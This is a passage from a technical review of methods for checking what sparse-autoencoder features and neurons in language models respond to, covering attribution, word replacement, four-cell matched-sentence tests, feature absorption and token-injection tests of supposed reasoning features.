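Arora and colleagues use the term "locality bias" for the assumption that the state at the firing token is enough to describe a feature. They argue that both usual sources of evidence, the top-activating examples and the list of tokens a feature promotes, have this bias. They instead compute an attribution profile for each neuron. One half lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, using input times gradient with the changes described above. The other half lists how much the neuron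 contributed to each candidate next token.

To measure locality, they chose 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took the first 128 tokens of each of 1,000 web documents, found the 20 examples on which each neuron was most active, and calculated how much of the attribution went to the nearest tokens. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activation only in the first three layers, and they explained less and less of it in later layers. This decline agrees with the activation trajectories that Foote and colleagues measured by cutting text away, which is encouraging because the two methods fail in different ways.

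The nearest tokens can have a low share even when no single distant token is responsible. Suppose eight nearby tokens score 0.5 each and 100 distant ones score 0.04 each. Both groups contribute 4.0, so the nearby tokens get only half the credit.

The evidence from SAEs seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Tokenized SAEs* estimates that 35% to 45% of the features in a GPT-2 SAE mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token presented alone after the start token. Of the 21 features the paper classifies by hand, 13 respond to one token or a small set of single tokens. One of the others, a real counterpart of the invented "flew to" feature, fires on whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize".

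The proposed reason is that short sequences dominate the training data. Some occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length, so an SAE trained to keep its average error low devotes many features to them. A minority of layer 8 features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features behaved in more interesting ways.

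These findings are compatible. Arora and colleagues studied neurons in a 32-layer model, while the SAE figures come from the much smaller GPT-2. Also, running a token alone tests whether it is sufficient to activate the feature, whereas attribution measures where the activation came from in a particular passage. The climate feature could score high on both measures for the word "climate", where it is strongly active and most of the activation is attributed to that word. An investigator who tested only that word would call it a single-token feature and miss that it also fires on "environmental" because of a word 21 tokens back.

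The first layer isn't always local either. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. Six attention heads in that layer spread their attention widely and pay only slightly more to some words than to others. Their combined effect on a neuron is therefore close to a weighted sum over the earlier tokens:

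context effect ≈ Σ_i p_i · c(t_i)

Here p_i is a weight that depends on position, and c(t_i) is a fixed amount for the token at position i. Gibson computes these amounts from the model's weights and one sample text. Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "London" raise its activation, and words such as "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it. Over 1,000 random texts, the median correlation between the approximation and the real effect of the six heads was about 0.95.

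That doesn't contradict the finding about the first three layers of Llama, which is an average over randomly chosen neurons. Gibson selected neurons for their sensitivity to the six heads and studied them in the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window, where far more earlier text is available than in a document cut at 128 tokens.

When a feature's cause is unknown, it makes sense to check the firing token and its nearest neighbours first, especially in a small model or an early layer. Comparing the feature's weights with the token embeddings, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does, is even quicker but covers only the direct path from the firing token's own embedding. If neither method explains the activation, attribution over the whole passage is the better next step.

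### Words that direct attention

The main weakness of DePass is that it holds attention weights fixed. A word can affect a feature by passing information to the token where the feature fires, or by changing where attention goes, so that information from some other word reaches that token. With the weights fixed, DePass measures only the first effect. The method that Arora and colleagues use also misses the second, because it blocks gradients through the computation of the attention weights.

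Kissane and colleagues' "board" feature, which fires on the final "black" in "blackboard: shared black", is probably an example of this. In the usual mechanism for repeated text, an early attention head stores at each position which token came before it, so the state at "board" records "black". At the final "black", a later head attends mostly to the position with the matching record and copies information about "board".

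Suppose, with invented numbers, that this head puts a weight of 0.9 on "board" and that a weight of 1 would contribute 9.0. The activation is then 8.1. Without a match, the weight on "board" is 0.05.

| Word | Score with attention fixed | Text after replacing the word | Activation | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "black" | 0 | "cardboard: shared black" | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| "board" | 8.1 | "blackmail: shared black" | 0 | 1 |
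| Final "black" | 0 | "blackboard: shared red" | 0.45 | 0.94 |

All three words are necessary, but attribution names only "board". The scores still add up perfectly to 8.1, and nothing in them hints that anything is missing. (In a real model the first "black" might get a little credit, because the record of it at "board" could travel along with the rest.)

To generate descriptions, Arora and colleagues highlight the tokens with high attribution, rather than the firing token, and ask a language model to describe them. This helps with a feature like the invented "flew to" one, since "flew" would now be highlighted. On eight groups of neurons, the model's descriptions predicted the attributions about as well as a human expert's, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779. But the description of the "board" feature would leave out the repetition, and it could still score well because the scores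 come from the same attributions.

Ordinary input times gradient gives some credit for directing attention, but very little when a clear match already draws most of the head's attention to one token. If the attention weight on "board" is w, its gradient with respect to the score that determines it is w(1 − w), which is 0.09 at a weight of 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99.

How much is lost by fixing attention depends on the heads involved. For the neurons that Gibson studied, the loss should be small, since the six heads attend in nearly the same way whatever the words are. There is still some loss because some of these heads put extra weight on very common words such as "the", which leaves less for everything else. The approximation assumes a typical number of common words, and on text from the Bible, where the number is unusual, it consistently underestimated the effect of context on a neuron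 that responds to religious writing.

### Using attribution and replacement together

Despite this weakness, attribution has advantages. It covers the whole passage at once. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four graphics processors. Attribution also keeps the text natural, so the objection about damaged text doesn't apply. And it can credit both "pilot" and "flight" when either is enough to activate a feature, which replacing one word at a time misses.

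The two methods therefore work best in sequence. An investigator can run attribution on 20 passages, then replace the three highest-scoring words and two low-scoring words in each, one at a time. With one substitute per word, this takes 100 runs, compared with 640 to replace every token if each passage has 32 tokens. Testing low-scoring words is essential because attribution gives low scores to words that only direct attention. Good candidates are earlier copies of the firing token and words next to a high-scoring one.

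If a word has a high score and replacing it sharply lowers the activation, the word is very likely a cause in that passage. If the activation barely falls, this suggests that another word can also activate the feature. If so, replacing the high-scoring words together will lower the activation. The rule for sharing out neuron activations may instead have scored the word too high, in which case the activation will stay high even when the other high-scoring words are replaced too.

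A large fall from a word with a low score is harder to interpret. The word may direct attention, or the replacement may have disrupted the sentence. Several natural substitutes will usually rule out disruption. A more direct test, constructed here for the purpose, is to run the altered text with the attention weights saved from the original run. If a is the original activation, a_k the activation after replacing word k, and f_k the activation after the same replacement with the old attention weights, the fall splits into two parts:

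a − a_k = (a − f_k) + (f_k − a_k)

The first part is the effect of losing the word's information, and the second is the effect of the change in attention. For "cardboard: shared black", the original attention weights would bring the activation back to 8.1, so the first part is 0 and the second is 7.65. The whole fall comes from redirected attention. For "blackmail: shared black", f_k is 0, so the whole fall of 8.1 comes from lost information. The replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original word, or the saved weights will apply to the wrong positions.

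## Test sentences that separate the pattern from its neighbour

Attribution and word replacement both start from a passage where the feature already fires, so their results may hold only for that passage. A more general check uses new sentences, some with both the claimed pattern and its neighbour, some with only the pattern, some with only the neighbour, and some with neither.

### The four-cell test

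For the invented "city names" feature, the claimed pattern is a city name and the neighbouring text is "flew to". Each cell below gives one example sentence and an invented mean activation, measured at the last word of many sentences of that kind.

| | City | No city |
|---|---|---|
| "flew to" | "She flew to Paris": 8.0 | "She flew to safety": 7.1 |
| No "flew to" | "She referred to Paris": 0.6 | "She referred to safety": 0.2 |

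Let m_PN be the mean with both the pattern and the neighbour, m_P the mean with the pattern alone, m_N the mean with the neighbour alone and m_0 the mean with neither. Then

pattern effect = ½[(m_PN − m_N) + (m_P − m_0)]

neighbour effect = ½[(m_PN − m_P) + (m_N − m_0)]

interaction = m_PN − m_P − m_N + m_0

A city adds 0.9 after "flew to" and 0.4 elsewhere, so the pattern effect is 0.65. "Flew to" adds 7.4 before a city and 6.9 before another word, so the neighbour effect is 7.15. The interaction is only 0.5, which means that the two contributions nearly add up. The description "city names" is wrong, and a correct one would name "flew to". (For two words, these are the Shapley values and the interaction from the replacement tests, averaged over many sentences.)

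Now suppose the means are 8.0 with both, 0.5 with the city alone, 0.6 with "flew to" alone and 0.2 with neither. The pattern effect is 3.85, the neighbour effect is 3.95 and the interaction is 7.1. This feature fires on a city after "flew to", so the description must name both. The two effects are misleading on their own, because a city adds 7.4 after "flew to" and 0.3 elsewhere, neither of which is close to 3.85. When the interaction is large, it is better to report all four means.

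If either part alone activates the feature, the interaction is large and negative, as it was for "pilot" and "flight". A feature that tracks the topic of travel could also show a neighbour effect in sentences this short, but adding sentences with other travel words, such as "She packed for Paris", would reveal that it tracks the topic.

As in the replacement tests, the calculation for SAE features should use the raw values from before the cut-off.

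### Writing matched sentences

The four sentences in a set should differ only in the two parts under test. This is easy to ensure with a frame that has two slots, such as "Last summer she ___ to ___", filled in four ways. Fillers for the same slot need the same number of tokens, so that the last word stays in the same position. They also have to make sense in every combination, as "safety" does after both "flew to" and "referred to". Each slot needs several fillers too. If every sentence without "flew" has "referred" instead, the investigator can't tell whether a change in the feature's activation comes from removing "flew" or adding "referred".

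Differences in layout are easy to overlook. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined the passages that Neuronpedia stores for fuzzing tests of GPT-2 small features. Each activating passage is 17 tokens long, and the feature peaks on the centre (ninth) token, which is always marked. In the non-activating passages, the centre token is almost never marked. A rule that checked only whether the centre token was marked scored higher than the language-model judges whose scores Neuronpedia had stored. A four-cell test has no judge that could use this shortcut, but layout can still distort the results. For example, if the sentences with "flew to" are longer, the firing token comes later, and the feature may be responding to position.

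The number of frames matters more than the number of sentences. Twenty sentences that put different cities in the same frame share all their other words, and those words may be the real cause of the feature's response. It is better to calculate the three quantities separately for each frame and then average them across frames. The standard error of each average is s/√n, where s is the quantity's standard deviation across frames and n is the number of frames.

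With 20 frames and a standard deviation of 1.5 for each effect, the standard error is 0.34 and the 95% interval is about ±0.7. A neighbour effect of 7.15 is then clearly above zero. The pattern effect of 0.65 could be zero, and is in any case far too small to justify the label "city names". Testing whether the city matters at all would take about 100 frames, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.3. If the four activations in a frame vary independently, the interaction's standard deviation is twice that of either effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many frames. For most purposes, 20 frames are a reasonable start, and they take only 80 runs of the model.

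The investigator should fix this number in advance, because anyone who keeps adding sentences until the interval excludes zero will find effects that don't exist. Alternatively, Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a sequential test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. Khera applies it to pairs of runs, one with a feature switched on and one with it off. The test should also suit matched sentences, since they come in pairs too.

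The sentences must also be new. The top passages have no examples for some of the cells, and the investigator came to suspect the neighbour by reading them. If an investigator screens 30 words and keeps the one whose replacement lowers the activation most, part of that fall is probably luck, and retesting the same passages will include the same luck. For the same reason, a description that changes after a four-cell test needs to be tested on another set of sentences.

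### Searching for close negatives

Writing frames by hand is practical for ten features but not for ten thousand. One alternative is to search existing text for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find them. The paper reports that close negatives are more effective at refuting descriptions, which tend to be too broad, and that these negatives expose biases in existing methods. It also breaks each description into components and refines it step by step. Separate components should make it easier to write a description such as "a city, after 'flew to'".

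Most scoring still relies on easier negatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores descriptions by detection with ten randomly sampled non-activating sentences per feature. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the odd passage comes from text that activates other features, so it will often be about something else. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives human annotators a harder task. They see a description and two texts of similar meaning, and must choose the one that activates the feature.

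A close negative for "She flew to Paris" might be "She returned to Paris". This sentence belongs in the cell with the pattern alone, and it shows that a city isn't enough to activate the feature. But a search for negatives can't return "She flew to safety", because that sentence activates the feature. Finding it requires a search for activating sentences that don't fit the description. A search that includes only negatives could therefore lead to the description "a city after 'flew to'" for a feature that doesn't require a city.

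Close negatives also show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. If a feature fires on 95% of city names, a search through a large corpus will still find many that it misses. Matched sentences avoid this problem because the investigator chooses them before seeing any activations.

### Agents that propose and test descriptions

Language models can also run the whole cycle of proposing and testing descriptions. *SAGE* gives GPT-5 the ten passages that most activate a feature and asks for four candidate descriptions. GPT-5 then writes test text for each candidate, receives the feature's actual activations on that text, and accepts, rejects or revises the description.

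The public description of one Qwen3-4B feature was English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". According to the revised description, it fires on the ending of "can't", so its activation depends on the preceding "can" as well as the ending. A Gemma 2 2B feature for locks in computer code stayed inactive on "He turned the lock on the door."

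*SAGE* compared its descriptions with those from Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. Generative accuracy measures how reliably new text written from a description activates the feature. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.59 for *SAGE* and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. Predictive accuracy on held-out text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71, as one would expect if many of the Neuronpedia descriptions named something that merely accompanies the cause. However, *SAGE* also revises its descriptions using the activations of newly written text, so its procedure optimises something close to generative accuracy.

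The agent can still accept a wrong description, because it only writes text that should activate the feature and checks that the activation is strong. For the wrong description "city names", it may well write "She flew to Paris", and the description will pass. Requiring the agent to fill all four cells would prevent this.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) focuses on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One agent writes a broad description from the passages that activate the neuron most, a second splits it into single conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. A fourth rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the correlation between the real activations and those a simulator predicts on held-out text. The first agent's prompt specifies that only text up to the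 activating word can matter, which should help keep later words out of the descriptions.

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, compared with the same system without the fourth agent. In layer 5 of Qwen3-4B, for example, the score rose from 0.489 to 0.589. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of many candidates, if the text used for choosing overlaps with the text used for the final score. More importantly, the agents write no new test sentences, so rewriting can't separate cities from "flew to" if the two also occur together in the held-out text.

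A neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, examined in NeuronScope, would be a good subject for a four-cell test. An earlier method described it as firing on certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often after a mention of a university or a state. NeuronScope instead gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world regardless of context. The last two differ on whether the neuron should fire on a town with no institution mentioned nearby. Comparing its activations on "The university in Corvallis", "The weather in Corvallis", "The university in autumn" and "The weather in autumn" would show how much the university contributes.

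In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) create new inputs to test neurons in image classifiers. They choose neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, and take the 20 images that activate each neuron most. They crop each image to the area with the highest activation, group the crops, and match each group to concepts from a fixed list. They then use an image generator to make new pictures of each concept and measure how often these pictures activate the neuron.

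The images that most strongly activated one neuron in ResNet-18 fit two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron's activation rate was 0.26 on new pictures of the beards and 0.98 on new pictures of the coat. The beard was a neighbour that was common in the top images but mostly irrelevant to whether the neuron activated.

Ji and colleagues' method had a mean activation rate of 86.29% across neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Part of this gain comes from the method's design, since it excludes neurons without a clear preference and rejects concepts that fail the check. In the final layer, where Ji and colleagues used other measures of description quality, the two methods scored almost the same. Image generators also add things that weren't requested, which Ji and colleagues partly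 acknowledge. For example, a generator asked for a dog collar will usually draw a dog as well.

### Rewriting a passage without the described property

Some descriptions are too abstract to test by filling a slot in a template sentence. If a feature is described as responding to a formal tone or to over-neat conclusions, a language model would have to rewrite the passage to remove that quality.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why this kind of check is useful. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues wanted to identify AI-written text and give readable reasons for each decision. They trained a simple classifier on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from Gemma 2 2B and kept only features whose descriptions scored above 0.7. On one unfamiliar test set, a version with further-trained SAEs had an F1 of 92.2%, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary neural detector.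 On text similar to the training data, it did worse, with 91.0% against 98.0%.

For the description score, a judge reads whole documents and predicts which ones activate the feature most. Like detection, this score can't distinguish a property from a phrase that usually appears with it. If AI-written text tends to contain both, the classifier will be equally accurate whichever one activates the feature, but a student accused of using AI could be given the wrong reason.

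In a rewriting test, a language model would produce two new versions of the document: one that removes only the described property, and a control that changes about as many words but keeps the property. If the activation is 6.0 on the original, 2.1 without the property and 5.6 on the control, the property accounts for 3.5 of the fall and rewriting alone accounts for 0.4. Without the control, the property would appear to account for all 3.9. A third version should remove the suspected neighbour and keep the property, because the fall of 3.5 doesn't show whether the property is sufficient to activate the feature.

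The control is especially important for these detectors because a student's essay rewritten by a language model is partly AI-written. Features that respond to AI-written text may therefore become more active, whatever the model was asked to remove. Rewrites also tend to change more than requested, so an investigator should compare the versions word by word and discard any rewrite that removed the neighbour as well as the property.

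### When a feature is silent for another reason

A feature may fail to fire on a sentence that matches its description even if it doesn't depend on nearby text. Tian and colleagues measured how common such failures are. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, without any description, and asked for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with a million features, 1,347 passed their filters and had descriptions scoring at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

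When generated texts fail to activate a feature, poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Human annotators, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So the failed texts lacked something that the features needed and people didn't notice, which may have been a neighbour. A feature with high sensitivity could also depend on a neighbour, because generated texts sometimes copy the wording of real examples. About 21% of generated texts repeated at least two tokens from a given real example, counting back from the activating token, and a phrase as short as "flew to" could easily be copied.

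Sometimes a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its pattern because a more specific feature fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a Gemma 2 2B feature that fires on words beginning with S. It failed to fire on "short", even though the model could still identify the word's first letter. A more specific feature for the word "short" fired instead. They call this "feature absorption".

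Absorption results from SAE training, which rewards reconstructing the model's internal state with as little feature activity as possible. "Short" always begins with S, so the SAE can include the direction for "begins with S" in the feature for "short" and use one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial case with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader direction stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

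Absorption can make a feature look as if it needs two things at once. For example, one feature might respond to all cities and a more specific one to cities that people are talking about. On "She referred to Paris", the specific feature would fire instead of the general one. The general feature's four means could then be 8.0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the same as in the earlier example of a feature that fires only on a city after "flew to".

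Absorption can also affect a single word. If "Paris" has its own feature, the general city feature may not activate on "Paris" in any sentence, and someone who tests only "Paris" would wrongly conclude that the general feature doesn't respond to cities. Testing many cities avoids this mistake.

To check for absorption, the investigator can look at which other features fire where the feature under test is silent and calculate how much they add in its direction:

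s_i = Σ_{j≠i} f_j (d_j · d_i)

Here f_j is the activation of feature j, and d_i and d_j are the decoder vectors of features i and j, scaled to length 1. If the specific city feature has an activation of 25 on "referred to Paris" and an overlap of 0.3 with the general one, it adds 25 × 0.3 = 7.5. That almost replaces the missing 8.0, which suggests absorption. In the real case, the "short" feature had about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the "begins with S" direction, but fired about five times as strongly.

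Overlap alone doesn't prove that the model uses the first-letter information in the "short" feature, so Chanin and colleagues tested this by switching the feature off. This reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After they removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

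A word can also lower a feature's activation, so that the word's absence appears to activate the feature. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study this in image models in *What is Missing?*. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and positive input from some other source. For example, a classifier may become more confident that a picture shows an Irish setter when the picture doesn't contain the snout of another breed.

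In the four-cell test, the replacement word could cause this. Suppose a feature fires on any city, but "referred" suppresses it. The means could again be 8.0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and "flew to" would seem necessary although it contributes nothing. The top passages wouldn't reveal the suppression, because they are the least likely to contain "referred". Hesse and colleagues make the same point about attribution, which can give a negative score only to something in the input. Their remedy is to also run attribution on other kinds of input, and to look for inputs that minimize the neuron's value before its activation function. For a language-model feature, that means recording pre-activation values.

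Two more test sentences and the overlap calculation can usually distinguish the three explanations. The table gives invented results for features that all have the same four means.

| Explanation | "She belonged to Paris" | "She referred to him and flew to Paris" | Added by other features on "She referred to Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a city after "flew to" | 0.6 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Absorbed on cities under discussion | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
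| Suppressed by "referred" | 7.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

"Belonged" is one of many possible replacements, and it could suppress the feature or trigger absorption too. If the feature doesn't fire with any of ten unrelated verbs and no other feature compensates, it very probably needs "flew to". If it fires with eight of them, the other two verbs need a closer look. Suppression may also weaken with distance, so "referred" should be as close to the city as the sentence allows.

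A feature for cities may fail to fire on "She referred to Paris" because of absorption, suppression or a missing neighbour. In all three cases, a monitor that relies on the feature would miss the sentence. Adding the more specific feature to the monitor would recover the missed sentences if the cause were absorption, but the monitor would need a different feature if the cause were suppression or a missing neighbour.

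## Inserting words into unrelated text: the case of reasoning features

Token injection is a quicker check than writing four kinds of sentence for every feature. An investigator inserts chosen tokens into ordinary text on which the feature is mostly inactive and measures whether it now fires. If it does, those tokens are sufficient to activate it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses this method on features that seem to encode reasoning. The described pattern is a kind of thinking, and the nearby text consists of stock phrases that go with it, such as "wait" and "let me check".

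### How a feature gets the label "reasoning"

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, claimed to have found 46 reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They began with vocabulary. They compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems, listed the words that DeepSeek-R1 used far more often, and removed those that are common in books. From the rest they chose ten words that seemed to mark uncertainty, reflection or the exploration of alternatives. They then scored all 65,536 features of an SAE at layer 19:

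ReasonScore_i = p_i · H_i^0.7 − q_i

Here p_i is feature i's share of all feature activation near the ten words, and q_i is its share everywhere else. H_i is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one, so a feature that detects a single word gets a low score.

"Near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. Galichin and colleagues wanted to include features that become active just before or after the model reflects. But a score based on this window can't distinguish a feature that responds to "wait" from one that helps predict "wait" or one that fires on the comma after it.

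The researchers read the passages for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46. To qualify, a feature had to fire where the concept was reliably present, do so in various reasoning tasks, and promote tokens that fit reasoning. The passages they print include "But wait, maybe the constant c" and "Alternatively, maybe the". A feature that fires on these passages could be responding to the model having second thoughts or to the word "maybe".

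Many other researchers select features by contrast, looking for those that are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests features chosen in this way. The researchers took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded a feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two means in units of the spread:

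d = (m_1 − m_0) / s

For the ranking, m_1 is the mean on reasoning text, m_0 is the mean on web text and s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. The ranking selects the top 100 features in each of 22 configurations. A configuration is usually one model, one layer and one set of reasoning texts, either difficult mathematics problems (s1K) or questions on many subjects (General Inquiry). The 14 main configurations use two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model, with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. Six more use other models, and the remaining two apparently repeat a main configuration with a different ranking.

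This selection seems to find something narrower than reasoning. The top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the Gemma 3 model and layer. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists. Cutting the passages to 64 tokens may also favour features that respond to stock openings, since a long chain of reasoning often starts with a restatement of the task and a promise to work through it.

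### Injecting a feature's strongest tokens

For each feature, the researchers ranked single tokens and sequences of two and three tokens by the feature's mean activation on them in the reasoning text. They then compared 500 untouched web passages with 500 that contained injected tokens. Four of the eight injection strategies inserted three single tokens at the beginning, between existing words, in place of random words, or in a comma-separated list. Others inserted two two-token sequences or one three-token sequence at random positions, or inserted tokens together with the ones that usually come before them.

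Cohen's d again measures the effect of each strategy, but m_1 is now the mean for the injected passages and m_0 is the mean for the untouched ones. The largest d across the eight strategies determines the feature's class.

| Class | Cohen's d | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 |
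| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or p ≥ 0.05 |

In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features were token-driven to some degree, but only 23% to 66% were in the strongest class. (The paper's first version, from January 2026, gives 59% to 94% for features that were token-driven to some degree.) The best d, averaged over the 100 features in each configuration, ranged from 0.52 to 1.47. These are large effects for a small change, since three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage.

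The appendix repeats the experiment on three other models, and the results vary much more. In this table, "selection d" is the mean difference between reasoning text and web text, and "injection d" is the mean effect of the best strategy.

| Model and reasoning text | Selection d | Injection d | Token-driven (strongest class) | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.85 | 0.91 | 37% | 17% |
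| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 1.02 | 0.61 | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.29 | 8% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, general | 0.76 | 0.29 | 6% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.28 | 2% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1% | 57% |

In the Gemma 2 models, reasoning text raises the features' activation more than twice as much as injecting tokens into unrelated text does. Something in reasoning text besides those tokens contributes to the activation, though it could be a longer phrase or a style of writing rather than reasoning itself.

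### How small an effect can count

Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 1.0 on untouched passages and 1.6 on injected ones, with a spread of 2.0. Then d = 0.6/2.0 = 0.3, and the feature counts as weakly token-driven. If both sets of activations follow a bell curve, a random injected passage activates the feature more strongly than a random untouched one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same means and spread could also arise if injection raised the activation by 6 in one passage out of ten and had no effect in the other nine.

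If this feature's mean on reasoning text is 3.0, the injected tokens account for 0.6 of a difference of 2.0, or 30%, which leaves most of the difference unexplained. Yet the procedure classifies the feature as lexical and drops it, because it tests only context-dependent features further. In Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of the features were in the weakly token-driven class.

Reporting how much of the difference between untouched and reasoning text injection reproduces would reveal such cases. The appendix has the numbers for one configuration, Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 on mathematics. The mean activation was 417 on untouched text, 550 on injected text and 558 on reasoning text, so injection reproduced 94% of the difference, which the paper describes as parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection reproduced only 36% of the difference in medians. A few features with very large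 activations probably dominate the means.

Luck explains little of the results, even though each feature is judged by the best of eight strategies. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that doesn't respond to any strategy has less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2. For the same reason, the significance tests add almost nothing to the thresholds for d. Taking the best of eight makes more difference for features whose true effect is just below a threshold. If the true effect is 0.15 for every strategy, a single measurement exceeds 0.2 about one time in five, and the best of eight independent measurements would do so more than 80% of the time.

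More seriously, taking the maximum obscures which strategies failed. A feature that fires when "wait" appears alone gets the same label as one that fires only after a particular three-token sequence. The comparison with untouched text also doesn't control for disruption, as replacement tests must. That would require a third set of passages with unrelated tokens inserted in the same places.

### Why injection mostly bypasses the neighbours

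The injected tokens are those on which the feature's activation is highest, so they are mostly its firing tokens. When injecting them into unrelated text activates the feature, the result supports the simplest possible cause, the firing token alone. This is evidence against "reasoning" as a description, but it doesn't test whether a neighbouring token causes the activation.

Only the strategies that also insert preceding tokens can provide evidence about the effect of neighbouring tokens, and they always insert the neighbour together with the firing token, never alone as a four-cell test would. In the Gemma 3 12B configuration above, putting single tokens at the beginning was the best strategy for 69.7% of features, and strategies that preserve context were best for only a small fraction. The researchers conclude that the presence of a token is usually enough, which is reasonable for this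 configuration, but strategies that weren't the best may still have had an effect.

Features that don't respond to injection need a closer look, because they may still depend on only a few nearby words. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire on "I" only when "First," comes before it. Nearly all of its activation would fall on "I", but inserting "I" into a web page would have no effect, because "I" is already common there and the feature needs "First," before it. The test would class this feature as context-dependent, even though two ordinary words cause it to fire.

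The appendix gives weak evidence that such features are common. It reports the share of each feature's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. In all seven combinations of model and layer, this share was higher for features selected on general questions than for those selected on mathematics. Injection should therefore work better on the general-question features, but it worked worse in six of the seven combinations. For Gemma 3 4B at layer 17, for example, the average share was 64% for general questions and 40% for mathematics, while the average d was 1.08 for general questions and 1.40 for mathematics. One possible explanation is that the general-question features fire on a few common words, but only when particular words come before them. Another is that those common words already raise the activation on unmodified web text, which leaves less room for injection to increase it.

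Inserting words could test whether a feature depends on a particular word near the token it fires on, if the investigator compared four versions of each passage, with the nearby word alone, the token alone, both, or neither inserted at the same place. The investigator would then have to measure the activation at every position, because a feature that fires on whatever follows the nearby word will fire on a word of the original text when the nearby word is inserted alone.

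### Texts written to trick the feature

In the 14 main configurations, 364 features were context-dependent. The researchers sampled up to 20 per configuration, 248 in all, for a second stage in which a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for counterexamples. For each feature, Gemini was given the strongest tokens and several passages with every token's activation, and it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote false positives, which contain the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and false negatives, which paraphrase the feature's top passages to keep the reasoning but avoid the pattern.

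The thresholds depend on M, the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the feature's highest activation on it exceeds 0.5M, and a paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 0.05M. If M is 20, these thresholds are 10 and 1. Gemini writes five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stops once three of each have met their threshold. These criteria are much stricter than requiring a d of 0.2.

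None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 from the three other models. Counterexamples were usually easy to find. In statistics for 153 features, 75% took no more than two rounds, and three used all ten.

The false negatives are the more convincing evidence. One Gemma 3 4B feature was active on a passage about sharing four bananas between two friends, in which the writer repeatedly announces the next step with "I should" and "I'll". The feature was inactive on a paraphrase that kept the division and the answer but dropped the first person, so it doesn't detect the arithmetic.

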